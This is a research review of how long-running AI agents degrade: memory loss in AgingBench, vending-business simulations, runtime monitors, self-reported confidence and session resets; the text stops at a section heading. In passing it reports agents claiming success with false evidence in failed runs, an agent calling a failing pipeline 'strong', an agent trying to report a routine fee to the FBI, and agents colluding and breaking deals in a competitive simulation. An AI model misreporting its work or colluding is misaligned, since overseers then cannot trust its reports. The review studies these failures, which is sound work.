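| Compression | Details disappear when the agent writes or rewrites its notes | The notes on a kitchen renovation say that the tiles have arrived, but no longer give the product code |
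| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Asked for your library card number, the agent gives your uncle's |
| Revision | Something changes, but the agent uses the old version | The agent sends a parcel to the flat you left in spring |
| Maintenance | A change to the agent removes something it knew | After an upgrade, the new model rewrites the notes and leaves out where you keep the spare key |

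One of their examples is a planner that keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it. Several of these mechanisms could together cause this. Suppose a user tells a meal-planning agent in March that a doctor has ruled out dairy until test results arrive in May. The agent saves this correctly. In April it condenses its notes, and the entry becomes "User avoids dairy", without the reason or the end date. Over the next few weeks the user plans meals with a sister who can't eat gluten and a colleague who is allergic to nuts, so the memory now holds several entries about diets.

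In May the user writes that the results were fine and they can eat cheese again. The agent saves a note about this but doesn't delete the old dairy entry. In June the user asks for a dinner plan, and the agent searches its memory for dietary restrictions. It finds the entries about dairy, the sister's gluten and the colleague's nuts, but misses the note about cheese because that note doesn't mention a restriction. It then plans a dairy-free dinner, even though the June session started with an empty context. The user may not notice the mistake because the menu looks sensible.

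### The aging benchmark

To measure these effects, Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench, a set of simulated histories of a user talking to an assistant. The six scenarios cover research, lifestyle, project decisions, software, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email. The researchers tested ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each.

The main experiments used 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. The user stated the basic facts in the first eight sessions, and later sessions added similar facts about other people. At ten points from session 8 to session 50, the researchers froze the memory and asked the same questions about those basic facts, which makes this a fair test of decline as the history grows. The questions were also answerable, since GPT-6 Sol got 99% of all the benchmark's questions right with the whole history in its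 context.

The table shows how accuracy on these facts changed between session 8 and session 50. GPT-4o mini is an old model, while GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are recent.

| What the model could use | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history, in its context | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| A search of the full history | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
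| A notebook that the model edits | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| A summary plus the latest session | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

The decline nearly disappears in the recent models when they have the full history or manage their own notebook. But an agent that works for months can produce more text than any context window holds, so it can't always be given the full history.

A better model helped much less when it had to search the history, because it can't use a passage that the search doesn't return. The store had lost nothing and none of these facts had changed, so the fall in accuracy comes from interference. The search returns a limited number of passages, and as the history grows, more of them are about someone else. GPT-4o mini increasingly gave another person's answer and rarely said that it didn't know, though the instruction to reply with only a name or number discouraged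 it from saying so.

The summaries collapsed partly because the researchers limited each one to about 2% of the words in the history it replaced, so some facts had to be left out. A higher limit might have preserved many of them.

Zhu and colleagues traced how one fact disappeared. In session 4, the user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. GPT-6 Luna rewrote a summary after every session, and the summary still mentioned the brand at session 30. But the summary had grown, and the line about the brand had moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. Over the next five sessions, the summary kept exceeding its word limit, so the software cut off the end, including the line about the brand.

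GPT-4o mini lost the same fact in a different way. It recorded VelvetEssence as a store, so from session 12 it answered with a neighbour's favourite brand, even though the right name was still in its notes. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. Much of the damage in both cases came from abrupt cuts rather than the slow wear that the word "aging" suggests.

### Changed facts and changed models

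Some facts in the histories changed repeatedly, such as which coworking space the user rented. Systems that kept every version often gave an outdated one. With GPT-6 Luna at session 50, MemoryOS gave outdated answers to 85% of questions about these facts, compared with 6% for the notebook and 4% for the summary plus the latest session. But the summary system had lost 97% of the facts that never changed. None of the ten systems did best on all four mechanisms, so the right choice depends on whether the agent's work involves mostly fixed facts or mostly changing ones.

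Questions about the changes themselves were harder. GPT-6 Luna was given full histories of 200 sessions in its context and asked how many versions of a fact there had been so far. It was right 92% of the time when there were six versions and 6% of the time when there were thirty, though it still named the current version 83% of the time. Counting thirty versions is harder than counting six, so the drop isn't a decline at the same task. The results suggest that an agent should keep a running count in a separate record instead of working it out from old conversations.

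To test maintenance, the researchers replaced the model writing the memory after it had reached session 30, kept the same model answering questions, and compared the result with a run without the swap. When GPT-4o mini took over the memory from GPT-6 Luna, an extra 18% of the stored facts were lost by session 50. The opposite swap saved 21%. Both figures varied widely between histories.

Upgrading the model can also make memory worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved facts in the summary system better than its successor, Haiku 5.5, and switching to the newer model made the system lose an extra 64% of its stored facts. Swapping models had almost no effect on systems that store separate entries and search them.

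An agent can get worse at old tasks even when it carries no memory forward. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and helper agents to the harness in stages, and some leading agents then fail tasks they could do before. The largest drop on the benchmark's measure of performance on earlier tasks was 34.7%, after helper agents were added.

The benchmark's histories are synthetic, and the 50-session versions contain as much competing material as 200 sessions would, so we can't use the results to estimate how many weeks a real assistant will last. The results may also overstate how well an agent does when it has to use its memory in a task. Accuracy was lower when agents had to write an email to "my current nutritionist" than when they had to say who the nutritionist was. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing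 name.

### Finding where the fault lies

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the agent failed to save a fact, failed to find it, or found it and used it badly. Zhu and colleagues separate these by running the same questions under three conditions. In the normal condition, the agent uses its own notes and its own search. With perfect search, it receives every relevant entry from its own notes. With perfect evidence, it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations. Both of the perfect conditions include the competing values, such as the uncle's card number, and don't mark which one is right. Then

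search error = accuracy with perfect search − normal accuracy

writing error = accuracy with perfect evidence − accuracy with perfect search

use error = 1 − accuracy with perfect evidence

Suppose an agent scores 60% normally, 85% with perfect search and 98% with perfect evidence. Its search then accounts for 25 points of the loss, its note-taking for 13 and its use of the evidence for 2. The researchers treat these figures as a guide to what to repair, not an exact division of causes.

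In one test, seven systems had to name the bank that the user's budget app connects to. Six answered StarlingBank, which belonged to someone else's app. Perfect search corrected three of the six. The other three needed the original conversations, because their notes no longer connected the right bank to the user's app. In the dairy example, both notes are still in memory, so perfect search would probably fix the June menu.

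Errors in use were 3% or less in every system tested when models got clean evidence. They were more common when the researchers mixed the same evidence into the material the agent had been working from. In this condition, use errors rose from 4% at session 8 to 20% at session 50 with the memory system Mem0, but stayed at 2% when the agent searched the raw conversations. This resembles the harm from distractors in a long context, except that here the distracting text comes from the agent's own memory system. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) automatically varied both the questions and the stored memories, and also found that agents sometimes misused correct memories.

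### Tasks in sequence, without a reset

AgingBench mostly tests whether an agent can recall a fact. *No Reset*, by Romain Froger and colleagues, tests whether agents become less reliable at whole tasks when the conversation, memory, files and results of earlier actions all carry over from one task to the next. According to Voss (2026) in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, *No Reset* turns two existing benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and GAIA2, into sequences of tasks. SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes GAIA2 as a set of simulated everyday applications such as email, calendars and shopping.

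Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences, though Voss gives no figures. Since so much carries over at once, a lower score could come from a longer context, bad notes, damaged files or all three.

Froger and colleagues also trained agents on sequences of tasks. Reinforcement learning normally rewards an agent for each task separately, so leaving a mess behind doesn't reduce its reward. In a sequence, the mess can lower the reward for later tasks, so training can teach the agent to avoid it. This training made agents more reliable, and the benefit transferred to other kinds of tasks without further training. At least some of the decline may therefore come from how developers train agents rather than from a fixed limit on how long agents can work.

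Carrying state over can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared research agents that kept their state between tasks with agents that started fresh. Keeping state helped most when time or computing power was short, and the fresh agents partly caught up when they had more of either. But the agents that kept their state sometimes applied an old lesson to a task where it didn't hold, which narrowed their search for a solution.

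In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis projects, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request on average late in a project than early on. They may have been checking their work less, or already done the groundwork. Clearing the working environment partway through raised scores on tasks where agents had been doing badly and lowered them where agents had been doing well. Some of that pattern is probably chance, since tasks chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on any second attempt.

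### A year of running a vending machine

The original *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, had an agent run a simulated business with one vending machine. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee were all simple tasks, but the agent's performance often deteriorated over a long run.

Even the best models failed in some runs. Agents misjudged when deliveries would arrive, forgot orders, or got sidetracked and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided it had closed the business. When the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

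These collapses had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. The harness dropped old messages once the context reached its limit, so the context stopped growing fairly early in a run, and further growth can't have caused a collapse months later. The agent could still have lost an important message, but the FBI episode looks more like the result of a single false belief that shaped every later decision.

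According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the newer version lasts a simulated year and averages results over five runs per model. It adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but its context holds only 69,000 tokens. It therefore has to rely on notes and reminders for everything except recent events.

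Current models can keep a simulated vending business going for a whole year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that in a competitive version of the simulation with several machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Andon Labs had earlier estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 a year in the version without competitors.

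An agent with a low final balance may have been a poor negotiator from the start, rather than getting worse during the year. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, did worse than Opus 4.7, and one of its weaknesses was dealing with adversarial agents. In *AutoVend* (2026), where an agent runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse, four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of restocking rules, which could also be due to a lack of skill. To find a decline, researchers would have to compare similar decisions from early and late in the same year, such as how much to reorder after an ordinary week.

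## Can a degraded state be detected while the agent is running?

Comparing early and late decisions can show that an agent got worse, but only after the run is over. An operator would rather find out during the run, before the agent spends another hour building on a broken file.

A useful monitor has to raise the alarm early enough to prevent harm and leave most good runs alone. Suppose an agent would succeed in 660 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches half of the 340 failures but also goes off in 20% of the successful runs. It raises 170 correct alarms and 132 false ones, so 44% of its alarms are false. The operator also needs to understand the alarm and know where to look, which is easier with a message that the agent has run the same failing test six times than with a score of 0.68.

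Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the monitor's ranking is wrong more often than right. AUROC only measures ranking, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still go off far too often if its alarm threshold is too low.

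### The Fatigue Index

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure fatigue in a language model. Its Fatigue Index combines three signals that a program measures as the model writes. One signal uses the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model's top layer produces for each token.

| Signal | What it measures | Penalty | Weight |
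|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, *A* | The share of the last layer's attention that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt | 1 − *A* | 0.40 |
| Entropy, *E* | How widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens | 0 if *E* is between 3.8 and 5.0; (3.8 − *E*)/3.8 if it is lower; (*E* − 5.0)/β if it is higher | 0.35 |
| Drift, *D* | The distance between the current hidden state and the one at the end of the prompt | *D*/κ | 0.25 |

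Each penalty has a maximum of 1, and β and κ are constants that the researchers fixed after a small trial. The idea is that low attention to the prompt may mean that the model is losing track of its instructions. Very low entropy means that the model is almost certain of the next token, as it is when stuck in a loop, and very high entropy means that it has little idea what comes next. The index is then

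Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

Suppose the start of the prompt gets 10% of the attention, the entropy is 1.9 and the drift is 60% of κ. The penalties are then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, and the weighted sum gives an index of 0.36 + 0.175 + 0.15 = 0.685. The alarm turns on at 0.50, so it would turn on here and stay on until the index fell below 0.40. Because of this gap between the thresholds, the alarm changed state only about 1.5 times per output, compared with about 20 times with a single threshold.

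Most of the experiments used OPT-2.7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2022, and no output was longer than 120 tokens. On one set of questions, Marwah and colleagues tested whether the index could pick out the most repetitive quarter of the outputs. Its AUROC was 0.976, but entropy alone scored 0.954 and drift alone 0.929. Repetitive text has low entropy almost by definition, so the index partly measures what it is supposed to predict. A program can also count repeated phrases without looking inside the model.

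Attention alone scored 0.31. Taken at face value, this means the more repetitive output had the lower attention penalty in about seven of every ten pairs, so the signal with the largest weight usually ranked the outputs in the wrong order. Marwah and colleagues justify the weight by arguing that attention reflects how well a model follows instructions, but the experiments measured repetition, not instruction following.

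The index also gives little early warning, because it mostly detects repetition that has already begun. Its correlation with repetition was 0.82 to 0.86 over the whole output but only about 0.4 over the first 20 tokens.

A more basic problem with the thresholds is that a typical output would set off the alarm almost at once, because the index jumps within the first five tokens and averages 0.81 to 0.83. One reason is that all nine models in a comparison of different sizes had an average entropy below the range that counts as healthy. Llama 2 13B Chat had the lowest average, 0.31, because it kept producing standard refusals, which are predictable text but don't show that the model has degraded.

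An agent's long context would make this worse. With a prompt of only 1,446 tokens, attention to the start of the prompt was already close to zero. If attention fell to zero, the attention penalty alone would add 0.40 to the index, so the index could never fall below the level that turns the alarm off.

The index therefore measures text degeneration rather than fatigue. A model has done almost no work after five tokens, and an agent may write 120 tokens in a single step. Marwah and colleagues call fatigue an analogy and claim to have validated the index only for detecting repetition. They did not test it on coding or tool use. It also requires internal values that model providers don't usually give customers.

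Other proposals have even less evidence behind them. *Automatically Managing AI Fatigue Through Performance Tracking and Memory Summaries* (Raithatha and Kayande, 2026) suggests watching an agent's word choice for signs of "contextual fatigue", but it describes an invention rather than an experiment. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability index for teams of agents and supports it with simulations.

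### The Cognitive Companion

*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tests two monitors that run alongside a model and give it advice when it seems to be looping, drifting off topic or stuck. In the first, the model monitors itself. After every second step, it receives the last three steps in a separate request and returns a verdict and, if necessary, guidance. This took about 11% of the running time.

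The second monitor is a probe, a statistical classifier that takes the hidden states at one of the model's 42 layers as input. The model already computes these states, so the probe added no measurable running time. Its best AUROC was 0.840 on 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. The labels came from the first monitor, so this figure measures the probe's agreement with that monitor rather than its ability to detect real decline. Khan and Khan also used the same 35 examples to choose the best of four layers. A second round of data collection produced only three degraded examples, too few for a valid AUROC.

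In an early test on the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), the first monitor cut the overlap in wording between consecutive steps by 52%. The larger experiment used a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, on six tasks with three runs per condition. The table shows how much each monitor changed the quality scores as an effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores.

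| Task | Model as monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Nature of consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Designing a startup | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choosing a database | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.47 |

On average, the first monitor changed neither quality nor repetition. The probe looks better, but its average falls to about 0.16 without the liar paradox. Khan and Khan conclude that monitors help on tasks prone to loops, such as the two paradoxes, and tend not to help on structured ones, such as the last two in the table. The first monitor's individual results don't support this, because they average close to zero for both kinds of task.

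The quality scores are weak evidence because the model graded its own work. Some runs matched or beat the baseline even though the monitor never intervened, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences. With two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the advice did not improve quality on any task. The runs in the main experiment lasted six steps and involved no tools, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours.

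### Alarms based on behaviour

Many developers use much simpler alarms. According to Khan and Khan, the coding framework OpenHands has rules for recognising five ways an agent can get stuck, and LangGraph, another framework, stops a run after 25 steps by default. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that looks for three or more failures in the same area and for any tool that fails more than 20% of the time. These rules need almost no computation, work with any model, and give the operator something to check in the log.

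Detection is difficult because successful agents do many of the same things as failing ones. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error, so an alarm triggered by any error would go off in most successful runs. The agent's response to errors may be more informative. Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. But a live monitor wouldn't be able to detect when that point had come.

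Another signal that is easy to detect is a tool call that the harness can't parse because its format is wrong. These calls appeared in 21% of Mittal's runs and were more common in longer tasks, though a longer run also has more chances to contain one.

Mittal recommends checking the result of each step wherever possible. A failed check is the clearest warning because it detects a mistake directly, so nobody has to infer one from the agent's behaviour. But someone has to be able to write the check, and it is easier to write a program that checks whether a set of accounts balances than one that checks whether a research agent is following the right lead.

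A capable model could judge the steps instead, but it may flag too many mistakes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), GPT-6 judges looked for the decisive mistake in recorded runs, and also marked a decisive mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. Live monitoring is even harder because the monitor can see only the run so far. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to raise an alarm at the earliest decisive error under this constraint.

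Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, compared live monitors for coding agents. Their own monitor is a small language model that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. It was also trained to estimate how many of the project's failing tests the unfinished code would already fix. It raises no alarms during the first 20 steps because early readings are too noisy. They set each monitor to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, then measured how many tokens it saved with Qwen3.6-27B. Their monitor saved 20.4%. A monitor that used repeated steps, token counts and the model's token probabilities saved 12.5%, and one that only counted steps saved 11.4%, so repetition and token probabilities added very little to counting steps. The text-reading monitor also worked on three other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, whose internal numbers it could not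 access.

### Bad runs and hard tasks

A step counter may predict failure well simply because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A monitor that ignores what happens during the runs, and gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it can't distinguish failing runs from successful runs of the same task, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

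The same thing happened with about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models:

| Information the monitor used | AUROC, all tasks together | AUROC, same task only |
|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate, ignoring the current run | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The first 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| The first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| The first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, published monitors and probes of hidden states also had AUROCs close to 0.5 early in a run. In a simulation based on recorded runs, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

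Failures were also harder to predict in better models. In another set of runs with 17 models, the same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Perhaps the failures that remain in a strong model look much like its successes. Whatever the reason, a monitor that works on an old or small model may not work on a current one.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested behavioural signals on 147,002 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. After 20,000 tokens, they counted repeated commands, error messages, edits, test runs and other signals. None of these separated good from bad attempts at the same task better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). A small language model trained to read the runs did no better. The two studies share 67,074 of these runs, so they aren't independent, but Srinivasan and colleagues found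 the same result with other models and another harness.

These tests measure early failure prediction, which is different from detecting decline. An agent can fail because it misunderstood a bug in its first ten minutes, without getting worse at anything. Also, 20,000 tokens is early in a run that may reach several hundred thousand, so a monitor that is useless at that point could still detect a decline in the fifth hour. To test this, researchers would have to score similar pieces of work throughout a long run and check whether the monitor raises an alarm before the scores fall.

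### Short tests during a run

The ten-minute reaction-time test for people is the same every time, so differences in task difficulty don't affect the results. The harness could also give a standard test to a copy of an agent's session, as Ding and colleagues did in their study of persona drift. The test doesn't delay the agent, and the server can reuse its cached values because the copy starts with the same tokens.

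The test needs enough questions to distinguish a real decline from chance. If an agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, it will get about 17 of 20 questions right instead of 19, which could easily be chance. With 200 questions, it will get about 170 right instead of 190, which is unlikely to be chance. Each question can go to a separate copy of the agent so that one answer doesn't affect the next.

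The questions can also target a particular fault. *CTXAgent* (2026) describes sessions of 101 to 115 turns in which an agent solves programming problems and sometimes has to answer a question from memory, without tools. The answer usually appeared between 3 and 90 turns earlier, and the researchers recorded whether compaction had happened since. If an agent starts to miss only the questions whose answers came before the last compaction, the operator knows the summary lost something.

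A model's answers can change without its work getting worse. In the persona study, the histories that changed models' answers also made their tool calls more accurate. A monitor based on the Assistant Axis could also raise false alarms, because a model can move away from its usual persona and still do its job well. A short test is useful as a warning only if its score falls before the agent's real work gets worse, and Ding and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that it does.

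### Can agents report their own decline?

The simplest check, asking the agent how it is doing, might fail for the same reason it might with the short sleepers, who barely noticed their own impairment. Agents can misjudge their condition even more. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent more than 7,000 messages into a machine-learning project reported, "Pipeline is in strong state". Its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline it was trying to beat. In *Failure as a Process*, agents claimed success with false evidence in 26% of failed runs, and they began to do so once they could no longer recover.

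In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, to state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Stated confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones poorly at the halfway point (AUROC 0.60) and better at the end (0.85). By then it is too late to prevent the failure, but the operator can still decide not to trust the answer.

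The signal is weak partly because agents often change direction. In one set of web research tasks, agents explicitly changed their approach at least once in 87% of runs, so low confidence halfway through a run may be about a lead the agent will soon drop. Agents changed direction less often in command-line tasks, where their actions have lasting effects, and the halfway AUROC was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. But Li and colleagues compared runs across different tasks, so all of these figures may partly reflect the models' ability to recognise a hard task.

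Stronger commercial models did no better in Kaddour, Patel and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). At three points in each of 100 programming tasks, a second copy of the model read the record so far and estimated the chance of success:

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
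| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

The estimates fell about as much over successful runs as over failed ones, so the decline alone is not good evidence that a model can detect its own degradation. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed runs.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite trend. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. The results may differ because Kaddour and colleagues took their estimates from a separate copy of the model that had not done the work. Training might make such reports more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a way to train agents to state their chance of eventual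 success at each step, and to measure this separately from task difficulty.

All of these studies are about predicting whether a task will succeed, which is different from detecting that the agent is working worse than before. An undegraded agent can correctly expect to fail at a task that is too hard for it. Researchers could test whether an agent detects its own decline by damaging its context by a known amount, for example by adding wrong totals to its history in the running-sum task, and asking it to estimate its accuracy on the next ten sums. An agent that could report its own decline would give lower estimates as the number of wrong totals rose, but only if its accuracy actually fell. The confidence studies here don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the experiment would be most useful on those models or their successors.

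## Does a reset restore performance, as rest does?

An operator who suspects that an agent has got worse can stop it and start a new session. Unlike a pause, this returns the model to its exact starting state, which is a fuller recovery than the short sleepers made after two nights in bed. But the new session lacks what the agent had learned about the job, and any damaged files are still damaged. A reset therefore helps only if the harm it removes outweighs the value of the information it discards.

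People don't face this trade-off when they rest. A programmer who comes back after a night's sleep still knows which file she was editing and what her manager told her not to touch.

### What each remedy keeps and discards

| Remedy | What the agent keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping old turns | The latest turns, word for word | Everything earlier, including instructions given only there |
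| Clearing tool output | All messages and a record of each tool call | The contents of old results, such as files it opened |
| Compaction | A summary of the session so far | Exact wording, and anything missing from the summary |
| Context reset | A handoff note and the files | The whole conversation |
| Fresh sub-agent | The main agent's own context, plus a short report | The sub-agent's intermediate work |
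| Memory clean-up between sessions | A rewritten set of notes | Entries that the clean-up merges or deletes |

Clearing tool output takes the least compute of these methods. The harness replaces each old result with a short placeholder, and the agent can run the tool again if it needs the contents. Compaction takes more compute because a model has to write the summary, but it also shortens the agent's own reasoning and the user's messages. The main agent can also hand part of the job, such as searching fifty files for one function, to a sub-agent. The search fills the sub-agent's context, and only the answer enters the main agent's context.

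*Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes a test of compaction on a research task. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to compare eight species used in ageing research, using a review of about 41,000 tokens for each. Without any remedy, the context grew to 335,279 tokens, 96% of it file contents. With compaction, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the conversation partway through. The summary contained all three main facts that were checked, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three obscure figures from the appendices. This was a single run, and the check only searched the summary for strings such as "18", which could appear there for other reasons.

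According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long runs, and many systems trigger it well before the context is full.

### A handoff note for a half-finished task

Suppose a coding agent has spent four hours speeding up the order-history page of an online shop. The harness is about to clear its context, so the agent writes this note for its successor:

- Goal: make the page load in under one second.
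- Rules: don't change the structure of the database, and ask before deleting anything.
- Done: the page now loads 20 orders at a time, which cut the loading time from six seconds to two.
- Tests: 41 of 44 pass. The other three still expect all the orders at once.
- Next: update those three tests, then find out why the address lookup is slow.
- Tried and abandoned: storing finished pages for reuse. The page loaded in 0.3 seconds and passed the same tests, but it sometimes showed one customer another customer's orders.

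Now suppose the agent leaves out the last item. Its successor has to cut a page's load time from two seconds to less than one, and storing finished pages is an obvious fix to try. The files contain no warning, because the first agent removed the faulty code. If the first agent took 60 steps to build this feature and discover the fault, and the successor has a 50% chance of trying the same thing, the omission wastes 30 steps on average. The successor may also miss the fault, since the tests pass. If it would do so in one in five such attempts, there is a 10% chance that the shop shows customers' orders to strangers.

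Keeping the whole failed attempt in the context can also hurt performance. Cheng and colleagues found that models often do worse when the context contains a failed attempt, even if they identify it as wrong. A short note on what failed and why should preserve the lesson while leaving much less of the faulty argument for the model to copy, though this needs testing.

Models differ in how well they write such notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two Claude models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Sonnet 3.5 had reached only the second town and had 31 files, two of which recorded almost the same facts about caterpillar-like creatures. Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files, one of which listed lessons from its failures. Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model, so better notes are only part of the reason it got further.

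The harness can also keep a full record elsewhere, so the agent can recover what the note omits. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which a log outside the context stores every event, and the agent can reread what led up to a particular action. But the successor in the shop example would check the log only if something indicated that the note was incomplete.

### Context anxiety

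Anthropic has published several accounts of using resets with its own models. One of them, *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025), compares sessions to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. According to the summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, even Claude Opus 4.5 with compaction failed to build production-quality applications from a brief description. Agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left half-finished, undocumented features for the next session.

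Anthropic responded by making agents build one feature at a time and leave written records for the next session. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner, Artem Bredikhin, who credits the structure: a list of features, compulsory tests, progress saved after each change, and a start-up script that gives every session a working application.

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes "context anxiety", the tendency of some models to wrap up their work too early as they approach what they take to be their context limit. This tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction wasn't enough, and Anthropic had to use full resets. Anthropic attributes this to compaction continuing the same session without giving the agent a clean slate. It is unclear why a model would still act as if its context were nearly full just after the harness had shortened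 it.

*Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) notes that Cognition had to rewrite its coding agent, Devin, for this model, partly because the model had the same habit of summarising its work aggressively near the end of its context. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving estimates that were precise but wrong. Cognition's fix involved turning on a million-token context window.

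If a larger window helps, the habit depends on how much room the model expects to have, not just on how much work it has done. In that case the model is more like a worker rushing to finish before the end of a shift than a tired one, since two extra hours would help the rushed worker but probably make things worse for the tired one.

The habit also went away without any change to the harness. In March, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had "largely" lost it, so the company dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. By April, Anthropic described the habit as gone and the resets as "dead weight". Resets that one model needs can therefore be useless for a later one.

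These are Anthropic's reports on its own products, without a controlled trial. Anthropic gives no figures for how often either model stopped early and doesn't compare the same model with and without resets. The newer harness also added a planning agent and a separate agent to check the work, so any improvement in the finished applications could have come from those agents.

Anthropic reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. Newer models seem to benefit more from compaction, though they may also just be better at searching. *Working at the frontier*, a customer story on Anthropic's site, describes how Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. It is marketing, so it is weak evidence of how well the model sustains its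 performance.

### When a shorter context helps

Two experiments on simple tasks seem to contradict each other. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns. The fewer turns the context included, the longer the sum stayed correct. But when Mittal shortened the history in other tasks, success fell faster as the number of steps grew.

The window probably helped because the only thing the model needs from past turns of the running-sum task is the current total, which is in its last reply. It can do the next sum with that total, the new word and the dictionary. Older turns add only length and old mistakes. Sinha and colleagues credit the improvement to the model seeing fewer of its mistakes, but the window also shortened the context, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. They warn that a fixed window works only when a task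 doesn't depend on anything far back.

One of Mittal's tasks was to track several account balances. If $40 goes into a savings account at step 3 and the account isn't used again until step 20, the last five turns before then don't include its balance. Mittal's harness carried some information forward, so the model may have lost less than this, but the paper doesn't specify what was carried. Mittal's explanation is that the model lost its earlier reasoning, which would fit Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, where the same loss ruined performance.

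Most agent work is more like the bank accounts than the running sum. An agent that kept only the last twenty turns would soon lose the user's original request.

### Compaction in jobs that last for hours

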